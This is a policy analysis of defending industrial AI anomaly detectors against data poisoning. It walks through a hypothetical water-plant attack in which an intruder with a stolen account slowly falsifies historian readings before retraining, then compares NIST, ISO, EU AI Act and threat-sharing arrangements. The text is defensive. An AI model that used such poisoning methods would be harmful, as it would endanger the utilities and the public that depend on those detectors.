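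His argument is weaker where a product needs an outside connection. CISA notes that some OT devices with built-in AI may require internet access to function. The operator then has to either do without the feature or open a conduit whose traffic is exempt from the default block.

The water plant's detector is a more serious problem for his view. Suppose the company has followed IEC 62443 carefully. Engineers sometimes have to correct stored readings after a meter fails, so one engineering account can write to the historian, and a conduit allows the connection from the engineer's workstation. In May an intruder takes over the workstation and the account, then lowers the stored flow readings slightly further each day. The firewall doesn't block the changes, because each one comes from an approved workstation, over a permitted connection, under a valid account. On 1 June the company trains a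 new detector on the false values.

Other requirements in the series would help more than the zones. Stronger authentication might have kept the intruder out of the account, and tighter permissions might have stopped anyone from overwriting readings. The company could keep the original values and store corrections in a separate column. Audit logs would show that the account had edited flow readings on 28 days in May, which would look odd if engineers normally made two corrections a month. At level 4 the series also calls for dual approval, in which two people confirm certain critical actions, but few town water companies would aim for that level. None of these measures checks whether a value is true, and the logs help only if someone reads them before the detector goes into use.

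Two equipment makers in the same article take this kind of misuse seriously, though both also sell security products or services. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation says that unexpected changes to process variables can signal a compromised system even when they come through authenticated accounts. She recommends comparing the changes with firewall and network records to tell maintenance from an attack. Shahzad Khan of Yokogawa warns that a poisoned dataset can skew a model's recommendations without operators noticing, and suggests provenance checks and monitoring for drift. Yokogawa's checklist also includes offline backups of the historian. With daily backups, the water company could compare the live database with older copies and find every row that someone had changed.

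Reynolds was speaking about AI inside control products, and his claim mostly holds for them. It doesn't extend to a detector that learns from the plant's own records, because an attacker with a valid account can corrupt those records through permitted connections.

### How a control overlay works

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that an organisation can select, such as "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access their job requires. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls preselected for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular situation. It can add controls to a baseline, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain how a control applies to a specific technology.

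NIST (2026) is preparing a set of overlays for AI and issued an outline of the first in January. The outline covers predictive AI and has two use cases. In the first, which is close to the water plant, a model analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures, and the organisation updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment turned out to need. The second is screening job applicants. NIST starts from the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and matches them to existing controls. NIST assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, then tailors the relevant controls to AI.

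Three of the eleven controls that NIST has worked out as examples bear directly on training data.

| Control | Existing idea | NIST's explanation for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Give users and programs only the access they need | Consider separate identities for training pipelines and monitoring tools; restrict service accounts to specific datasets |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Define measures of quality for development | Include the reliability of training data and resilience to known attacks; do not expect to deploy a model that misses the organisation's targets |
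| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Monitor systems automatically | Track interactions with all datasets; identify attempts at poisoning or evasion |

AC-06 is the control that would take the least effort to apply to the stolen account scenario. The retraining script would run under its own identity, which could read the historian but not write to it, and the engineer's everyday account would lose its write permission. To write to the historian, an intruder would then need a rarely used account, where any activity would stand out.

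SA-15(01) comes closest to a measurable test of resistance to poisoning. The water company could corrupt 1 per cent of the rows in a copy of its training data, retrain the model on that copy, and check the retrained model against the company's limit of two missed attacks in twenty before deploying anything. Like ETSI, NIST lets the organisation choose the figures, but NIST links them to the decision to deploy. The control is not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had adopted only that baseline would need to add it.

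SI-04(02) is the most ambitious of the three and the least explained. NIST expects automated methods to identify attempts to poison a model but does not suggest any. At the water plant, software could easily record that an account had edited a flow reading, but the engineer would probably have the harder task of deciding whether the edit was an honest correction.

NIST has so far not changed the wording of any requirement in its eleven examples. In ten of them, it tailors only the discussion that accompanies the control. In the eleventh, on vulnerability scanning, it also fills in when to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation bases on risk. This makes the overlay easy to add to an existing security programme, but a company could meet the original control and give the AI discussion little attention.

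NIST proposes to include some promising controls that have no tailored text yet. They cover information integrity (SI-07), accepting input only from trusted sources and in approved formats (SI-10(05)), and provenance (SR-04). The integrity control could support a daily hash of the historian's rows. The rule on trusted sources would do less against a stolen account, because the historian would accept the account as trusted.

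NIST's public draft is late. NIST had planned to issue it early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

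### What the Cyber AI Profile adds

The overlays give security staff individual controls to apply, while NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to help them decide what to address first. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), gives each outcome a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 in each of three areas, which are protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for security ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

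The water plant's detector falls under both "Secure" and "Defend" because it is an AI system that needs protection and a tool for catching attacks. Megas and colleagues give stored data priority 1 under both. They name poisoning among the concerns and write that a model will not train well if someone tampers with its data, but that the mitigations, such as encryption and backups, remain the same as for other software.

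Encryption and backups only partly protect a plant's data. Encryption would stop a thief from reading the historian's disk, but an authorised account could still write false values to the database. Backups help only once staff know when the tampering began.

Megas and colleagues give protecting data in transit priority 3 for all three angles. That may be reasonable in a bank or an office, but a plant operator should probably give it a higher priority, because the links from the meters are an obvious place to tamper with readings. The profile lets organisations set their own priorities.

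Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May. The project page, now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### ISO/IEC 27090

An international standard on the same subject is further along. ISO (2026) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090 in October, and a copy costs 204 Swiss francs. It gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating AI-specific security threats, including data poisoning and model theft, throughout a system's life. ISO regards established security practices as still essential, but argues that they may not fully deal with these threats on their own, because manipulated training data can affect how a system behaves. In the Cyber AI Profile, by contrast, Megas and colleagues treat the familiar mitigations for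 stored data as sufficient.

Work on the standard began in 2022. ISO27001security, a website that follows the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards, said the draft gave about a page of advice on each threat, explaining the threat, the possible consequences of an attack, and how to detect and mitigate it. That is more than CISA gives on poisoning, but the advice is meant for every kind of AI system, so a water company would still need to turn it into checks on flow and pressure readings.

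### What an operator can be audited against

Most of these documents cannot support an audit because they lack a finished set of requirements, a way to check them, or both.

| Document | Status | Basis for an audit today? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Published December 2025 | No; voluntary advice, though a contract can turn parts of it into duties |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Published series, under revision | Yes, for industrial security in general |
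| SP 800-53 | Published catalogue | Yes, for the controls an organisation has selected |
| NIST's overlay for predictive AI | Outline, January 2026 | No |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | No; usable for self-assessment |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published October 2026 | Not by itself; it gives guidance rather than requirements |

ISA/IEC 62443 is the natural choice for the water company. Part 2-1 contains requirements for an operator's security programme, and ISA's 2025 technical report TR62443-2-2 adds methods for assessing and validating a plant's overall protection. Many certificates under the series go to products and suppliers, so a buyer should check what a certificate covers. For example, a vendor's certificate for a controller is not evidence that the historian that receives its readings is secure.

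US federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 control catalogue, and a town's water company can adopt it voluntarily. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, provides procedures for assessing the controls. Companies already certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, could instead use their existing audits. The auditor checks whether they have assessed their risks, and could use ISO/IEC 27090 to question an assessment that omits poisoning.

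In any of these audits, the assessor could ask who can write to the historian, test those permissions and inspect the logs, but would have no published pass mark for the detector's resistance to false data. The company could partly make up for this by adding its own rule to the scope, such as requiring a second person to approve every edit to stored readings before the monthly retraining. An assessor could check compliance with that rule using a year of logs.

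## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty and the standard meant to support it

The European Union's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. At the water plant, the vendor would normally be the provider and the water company the deployer.

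### What Article 15 requires

The duty is in Article 15 of the Act, which has five paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Passing an acceptance test in January would not be enough if the plant trained a new detector in June that missed attacks the January one caught.

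Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider could measure this on clean data, because the paragraph does not require a figure for accuracy after poisoning.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The hour of attack data that entered the plant's records through a clock error falls under this paragraph, since nobody tampered with the training set. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

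The water plant has a very similar loop, because the detector's own alarms help decide what enters the next month's training data. The slow poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied exploits this loop. The risk is the same, though a vendor might argue that a missed alarm is not a "biased output".

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. In model poisoning, an attacker manipulates pre-trained components used in training, such as a partly trained network that a vendor buys from another company.

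An intruder using a stolen account is clearly an unauthorised third party, but an angry engineer with permission to edit the historian may not be, even though his false readings would do the same damage.

The Act separates accidents from attacks more sharply than machine-learning researchers do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) explains that robustness research covers unwanted changes in a model's output from either cause, whether the problem lies in the model, its input or its training data. A vendor that tested its detector against corrupted rows would therefore produce evidence for both paragraph 4 and paragraph 5.

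### What "where appropriate" leaves open

The legal text requires measures against data and model poisoning "where appropriate", but the Commission's short summary above it omits that phrase, so someone who read only the summary could think that every high-risk system needs them. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the legal text, because the solutions have to suit the risks and circumstances.

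On a narrow reading, a provider can leave out a measure only if the attack could not happen. For example, a model that never retrains after delivery needs no check on new data from the customer's site. A broader reading also lets the provider leave out a measure that costs too much for the risk it reduces. The water plant's detector learns every month from meters that are hard to guard, so on either reading its vendor would struggle to justify having no protection against poisoning.

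The plant's existing filter counts as a measure against bad training data, even though slow poisoning gets past it. Article 15 sets no maximum false-negative rate and no share of corrupted rows that a detector must tolerate. The provider decides how much protection is appropriate, and an authority might not examine that decision until after an incident.

Paragraph 2 could eventually lead to some numbers. It requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity, though a test with corrupted training data could still count as a test of robustness. Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and offer their analysis partly as input to these benchmarks. However, the Commission only has to encourage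 this work, and paragraph 2 does not require providers to use the results.

### When industrial AI is high-risk

An industrial AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes of the EU AI Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI used as a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws can also be high-risk.

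Both routes depend on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not serve a safety function. A model that schedules pump maintenance to save money would therefore usually not qualify, unless its failure could hurt someone.

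Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but do not create duties of their own. If the vendor sells the water plant's detector only as a tool for spotting intruders, and its alarms appear on the shift supervisor's screen, the detector is probably not a safety component. If it failed, the plant would still have its ordinary alarms and fixed limits on tank levels.

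If the detector can also stop the pumps, a missed attack could let a tank overflow, and a false alarm could cut the pressure in the mains. The detector would probably be high-risk because it would help control a physical hazard, and the vendor could hardly describe its purpose as cybersecurity alone.

A system that raises alerts without controlling anything is not necessarily exempt. Recital 55 cites systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, and such a system may do no more than warn staff. If the vendor promised that its detector would warn of dangerous chlorine dosing, the detector would have a safety purpose even if a person had to close the valve.

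Providers determine the intended purpose of their products, so they have a reason to write "cybersecurity" in their brochures and leave out "safety". The test of whether a failure would endanger people limits this tactic, because it does not depend on the provider's description.

If the water company connected an alert-only detector to the pumps, it would probably become the provider and take on the provider's duties. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that when another provider modifies a system, the first provider must still cooperate and supply documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing. The water company could rely on this duty to ask whether the vendor had ever tested the detector on poisoned data.

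A provider can also argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document this assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can request the assessment.

The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act, including Article 15, no longer applies directly to products covered by that regulation. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The French workplace-safety body EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle not need separate assessments for a safety component under the AI Act and for the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation.

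Other industrial products, such as pressure equipment, remain under the AI Act itself. AI in these products is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment because of health or safety risks.

The table gives the likely result for five industrial systems.

| System | Likely position | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that only alerts staff to suspected intruders | Not high-risk | None under Article 15 |
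| The same detector with the power to stop pumps | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Model that schedules maintenance to cut costs | Usually not high-risk | None under Article 15 |
| Model that stops a press when a hand comes near | Covered by the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Model that keeps a boiler's pressure within safe limits, in a product that needs third-party assessment | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

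### Who checks the detector

A provider of AI for critical infrastructure assesses its own system, and no outside body has to take part. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and the conformity assessment guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces it. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and later monitoring match the documentation. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment for these systems in future.

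A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If this exception covers a detector that a plant retrains from scratch every month, the vendor can describe the retraining once and avoid twelve assessments a year.

This is practical, but a poisoned model in the fifth month might not trigger a new assessment. A careful vendor could prevent this by documenting limits as well as the procedure. If the planned change covered only models that met the plant's limit of two missed attacks in twenty, a model that missed eight would fall outside it.

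### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. This means a regulator treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise (Help Net Security, *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment*, 2026). If an authority doubted the vendor's detector, the vendor could show that it had followed the standard. Without a harmonised standard, it would have to explain from the beginning why its measures were appropriate.

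A standards body cannot decide on its own that following its standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to ETSI (2025), which compares the Act with ETSI's own standards programme, a harmonised standard is developed at the EU's specific request and is cited in the Official Journal. EN 304 223 has not been cited there for the AI Act. A vendor can still include it in its technical documentation as evidence of good practice, but an authority does not have to presume compliance on that basis.

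The presumption also covers only the articles that the standard supports. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first citation for the AI Act, that of EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who apply it get a presumption for Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a vendor no presumption that its detector resists poisoning.

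### The draft standard for Article 15

*prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards organisations (the third is ETSI), wrote it at the Commission's request. It is mainly for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

The draft covers organisational and technical measures and, according to its scope, provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. EN 304 223 contains no comparable statement. The definition of data poisoning requires an attacker, so it again excludes the clock error, but it covers false data supplied to a model in use as well as training data.

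Clause 10.1 covers data poisoning in five parts, which follow the verbs in Article 15. The examples below show what each part could mean at the water plant.

| Part of clause 10.1 | Possible measure at the plant |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Remove write access to the historian from everyday accounts |
| Detect | Compare stored flow readings with independent measurements |
| Respond | Stop using the suspect detector and bring back an earlier one |
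| Resolve | Remove the false rows and train again |
| Control | Keep fixed tank limits that work even when the detector fails |

Clause 10.2 applies the same five headings to model poisoning. Clause 11 covers testing, with separate parts on resistance to poisoning, acceptance criteria, and the events in a system's life that trigger tests. Clause 11 goes further than EN 304 223, which requires security tests but doesn't specify one for poisoning.

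However, the part on poisoning tests is less than a page long and has to cover every kind of high-risk AI, so it probably leaves the provider to choose the share of corrupted rows and the pass mark. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The vendor of a water detector would need a good reason to skip a poisoning test, since it can run one on a copy of a month's data.

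The draft standard, prEN 18282, does not cover conventional cybersecurity. An intruder who used a stolen account to rewrite data in the historian would exploit a conventional weakness to carry out an AI-specific attack. The vendor could therefore meet the standard and still depend on the water company to protect its accounts, for example under ISA/IEC 62443.

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18282*, went to national standards bodies in May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German body, accepted public comments until 15 July. The draft's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and lists it as not harmonised. The Commission would still have to cite the standard after publication, and it can limit the citation to parts of the text.

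CEN and CENELEC (2025) have tried to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final formal vote when the consultation gives a positive result. They describe this as exceptional and temporary, and leave comments from the consultation for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weakness that an engineer spotted in the poisoning test in June 2026 might remain in the first edition.

In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's maladministration watchdog, also called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. Transparency matters because vendors may later cite the standard as proof of compliance, and it matters more if the drafters skip a vote.

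### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for systems under Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the first deadline to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because the standards and the national authorities that will supervise the law were late. It argues that applying the duties on time would have raised costs too much. This argument is fair for Article 15, because in August 2026 the only dedicated standard was a draft, and each vendor would have had to guess which defences against poisoning were appropriate. Some would have paid for tests that the final standard did not require, and others would have done too little.

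The new dates are also fixed. A&O Shearman notes that they replaced a Commission proposal to link the start to the readiness of supporting measures. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will apply on those dates even if the Commission has not cited prEN 18282 by then.

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Creates Industrial Safety Gap* argues that the later date for rules on AI in products leaves industrial safety risks without proper oversight. That criticism is too broad for machinery because, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own health and safety requirements. The gap is in the AI-specific rules, and general safety rules may not address risks such as poisoning well.

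The exemption for older systems is a stronger objection. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change. A vendor that sold its first pump-stopping detector in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2032 without meeting those duties. Monthly retraining changes the detector's learned values but arguably not its design, so it might not end the exemption.

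The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. This deadline may help where a town runs its own waterworks, but whether a separate water company counts as a public authority could depend on how the town set it up. The open-ended exemption is harder to defend than the extra time to finish the standard, because it leaves a vendor that already knows its product is vulnerable to poisoning with little legal reason to redesign it.

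### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. That act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. If a high-risk AI system meets the act's essential cybersecurity requirements, it counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

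In the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for its product's compliance. A declaration that covered passwords and software updates but not training data would not meet the duty to address poisoning. The rule also does not replace Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so the vendor would still have to deal with clock errors and feedback loops.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are arriving faster than those for Article 15. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. ETSI had released 17 further drafts in August, for products such as password managers, connected toys and network devices. Several would require modern encryption, secure default settings, a software bill of materials and updates after sale. These requirements would help secure the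 vendor's software, but none would show that someone had falsified the training data.

The Cyber Resilience Act will matter most for the detector that only raises alerts. That detector may fall outside Article 15 as a pure cybersecurity tool, but the Act's product rules will still apply because a vendor sells it as software in Europe. Those rules cover what the vendor delivers, but probably not each new model the water company later trains for its own use. The company should therefore ask in its contract for a poisoning test it can repeat after every retraining.

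## The planned US information-sharing centre for AI threats

A water company can test its detector against the kinds of corruption it knows about, but it also needs to know which kinds attackers are using. In the United States, organisations share much of this information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). These are membership bodies for exchanging threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, in a form others can act on. In July 2025 the White House proposed an ISAC for AI threats, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had launched.

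### How the electricity sector shares warnings

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability rules. Companies that own or operate parts of the grid join for free. NERC funds the centre mainly through a charge on the companies that supply electricity to consumers, and these companies pass the charge on in their bills.

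E-ISAC members use a secure website to report phishing emails, malware, suspicious network addresses, and physical events such as a drone over a substation. Reporting is voluntary, except for a few reports that grid rules require. Some utilities also pay to join a programme in which sensors at the edge of their networks collect traffic data, which E-ISAC analyses with a US Department of Energy laboratory. In return, members receive alerts, analysts' reports and briefings, and can take part in a large exercise every two years.

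NERC can fine a utility for breaking its security rules, so members would send E-ISAC little if NERC's inspectors could read their reports. E-ISAC therefore keeps its work separate from NERC's enforcement staff. Its analysts also remove the sender's name before passing on a report, unless the sender lets them use it. The details of a report can still identify the sender, for example if the report is about an anomaly detector at a tidal power station and only one company on the continent runs one.

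The sender can also limit how far a warning spreads by marking it under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Mark | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
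| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The marks have no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores one mainly risks losing the trust of the other members.

Suppose a grid company finds that an intruder edited stored frequency readings just before a monthly retraining. It reports to E-ISAC how the intruder got in and what he changed, and marks the report TLP:AMBER. E-ISAC removes the company's name and warns other members, whose engineers can search their own data historians for similar edits. But those engineers can't forward the warning to the vendor of their detector without the sender's permission, because TLP:AMBER lets them share it with clients but not suppliers.

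A water company with the same detector might never hear of the attack. Its sector has a separate centre, WaterISAC, and E-ISAC could pass the warning there only if the sender's marking allowed it. The main argument for an AI-ISAC is that attacks like this one can spread with a product from one industry to another.

### What became of the AI-ISAC

Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security is to create the centre with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

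On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that talks between government and industry were continuing. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and gave no launch date. Andersen didn't want the centre to duplicate existing private groups, and he wanted it to satisfy companies enough that they would not later set up a parallel one.

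A private body, separate from the federal centre, also uses the name AI-ISAC. A company invited by an "AI-ISAC" should ask who runs it, who will see the company's reports and which legal protections apply.

The next federal step was an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", but does not mention the AI-ISAC. Companies join the clearinghouse voluntarily. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms that they are real, and helps decide which to fix first.

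The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Utilities and banks will use it alongside AI and cybersecurity companies, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle first validates reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already uses to coordinate vulnerability disclosure.

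This process suits flaws in code. If the database software behind the water plant's historian let strangers log in without a password, a report to Gold Eagle could lead to a patch for every customer. The process would do less about the intruder who used a stolen engineering account to lower the stored flow readings in May. The software accepted a valid account, so there may be no flaw to patch, and other plants would need a description of what the intruder did.

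In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralise information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. That would make it similar to an AI-ISAC, but the order itself mentions only software vulnerabilities. CRS also notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive model details and threat data. An AI-ISAC would carry the same risk, because a collection of reports on which detectors had failed would be very useful to someone planning to poison one.

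The government does not appear to have cancelled the AI-ISAC or explained whether Gold Eagle replaces it. For now, a water company can't join the AI-ISAC or base plans on it.

### A new centre, existing centres or a government exchange

Supporters of closer sharing often cite the threats that AI companies can detect. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model from the AI company Anthropic to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring. CNAS concludes that sharing between AI companies and government is essential, and Hersman (2026) argues for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

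The espionage example is less relevant to a water plant, where the operator trains its own small detector and no AI company monitors it for misuse. An AI-ISAC that mainly served developers of large language models could miss poisoned industrial detectors, so its members would need to include operators and industrial vendors.

IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, opposes a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or customised malware. The government can already send intelligence on AI threats to the existing centres through trusted channels. Those centres understand their own industries and exchange warnings through the National Council of ISACs.

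The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about industry knowledge is sound. A water engineer is more likely than an AI specialist to know whether a slow fall in chlorine readings is suspicious or just seasonal. The comparison with phishing fits attackers who use AI to write convincing emails, but it works less well for poisoning attacks, where the AI is the target. After a poisoning attack, someone has to understand how the detector learned from the false readings, and few sector centres are likely to have staff who do.

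As a reasonable compromise, the operator could report to its own sector's ISAC, which would call on a small AI team shared by all the centres. WaterISAC could judge whether the readings made sense, the AI team could work out how the attack succeeded, and both could warn other sectors that use the same product. This would cost less than a new membership body, and a utility with three office staff would not have to follow another set of alerts.

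Companies have not waited for the government to choose, so the parallel group that Andersen hoped to avoid may already be forming. AT&T and seven other communications firms founded a non-profit centre in 2026, partly because attackers were using AI (ExecutiveBiz, *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*, 2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026).

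A government agency can also run the exchange itself, as CISA does through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments.

| Arrangement | Who favours it | Advantage for the water plant | Weakness for the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI-ISAC | The AI Action Plan | Warnings about a product could reach every industry that uses it | Large AI developers might set the agenda |
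| AI work in existing ISACs | IT-ISAC | Staff already know the industry and its members | A warning may stay within one industry |
| Government-led exchange | CISA, through the JCDC | CISA can compare reports across industries and draw on government intelligence | Companies may hesitate to tell a government agency about a failure |

### Reporting an attack under the JCDC playbook

CISA published the JCDC's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with companies and other agencies in 2024. It explains how to share information about AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, so no one is required to follow the playbook's checklist.

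The checklist covers what happened, how the reporter detected it, the affected AI system, the attacker's methods and technical traces, the consequences, and any steps the reporter has taken. The reporter can add a TLP mark to control who sees this information.

The water company could answer most of this after the May attack. Its audit logs show the 28 days of edits, the workstation the intruder used, and possibly the outside address he connected from. The affected system is the detector trained on 1 June, and the company has since closed the account and gone back to April's detector. The consequences would be harder to report, because the company can't easily know whether any attack occurred that the June detector missed. It could replay its twenty simulated attacks against the June detector and report how many it missed.

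CISA then analyses the report and compares it with others. If the same outside address had appeared at a gas company, for example, CISA could notify both. It can also share an anonymised warning with JCDC partners, work with the vendor on a fix, or publish an advisory for everyone.

How well CISA responds depends on its staffing, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote in February that the agency was trying to fill its "depleted ranks". A report about a poisoned detector takes longer to assess than a malicious web address because an analyst has to understand the industrial process as well as the intrusion. The answer may be of little use to other plants if it arrives after they next retrain their detectors.

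### Why companies keep quiet

A company that reports a poisoned detector takes on legal and commercial risks, while the benefits go mostly to other companies. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to fix the problem without reporting it.

Reporting an incident could expose a company to liability, because a customer or neighbour could use the report as evidence that the company had protected its data badly. The vendor has a similar worry, because every other customer would learn from a warning about one poisoned detector that theirs may be vulnerable. If the vendor names the wrong product or attacker, it could also face a claim from the company it blamed.

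Antitrust law requires competitors to be careful about what they discuss. Several detector vendors could benefit from comparing how attackers had tampered with a certain flow meter, for example, but the meter's maker might accuse them of colluding against it. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed this concern in an earlier policy statement. When the law that now protects such sharing lapsed, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that companies consult that statement.

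**Disclosure.** A regulator that reads a voluntary report might open an investigation. A town's water company may also be subject to public-records laws, so a journalist could request a report that the company sent to a government agency in confidence.

To explain why the detector missed the false readings, the vendor might have to reveal trade secrets, such as which signals the detector uses and what its alarm threshold is. A competitor could copy this information, and an attacker could use it to plan the next attack.

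These risks are harder on small operators. A national grid company has lawyers who can remove sensitive details in an afternoon, but a small water utility may have to pay for outside advice before it can share anything.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

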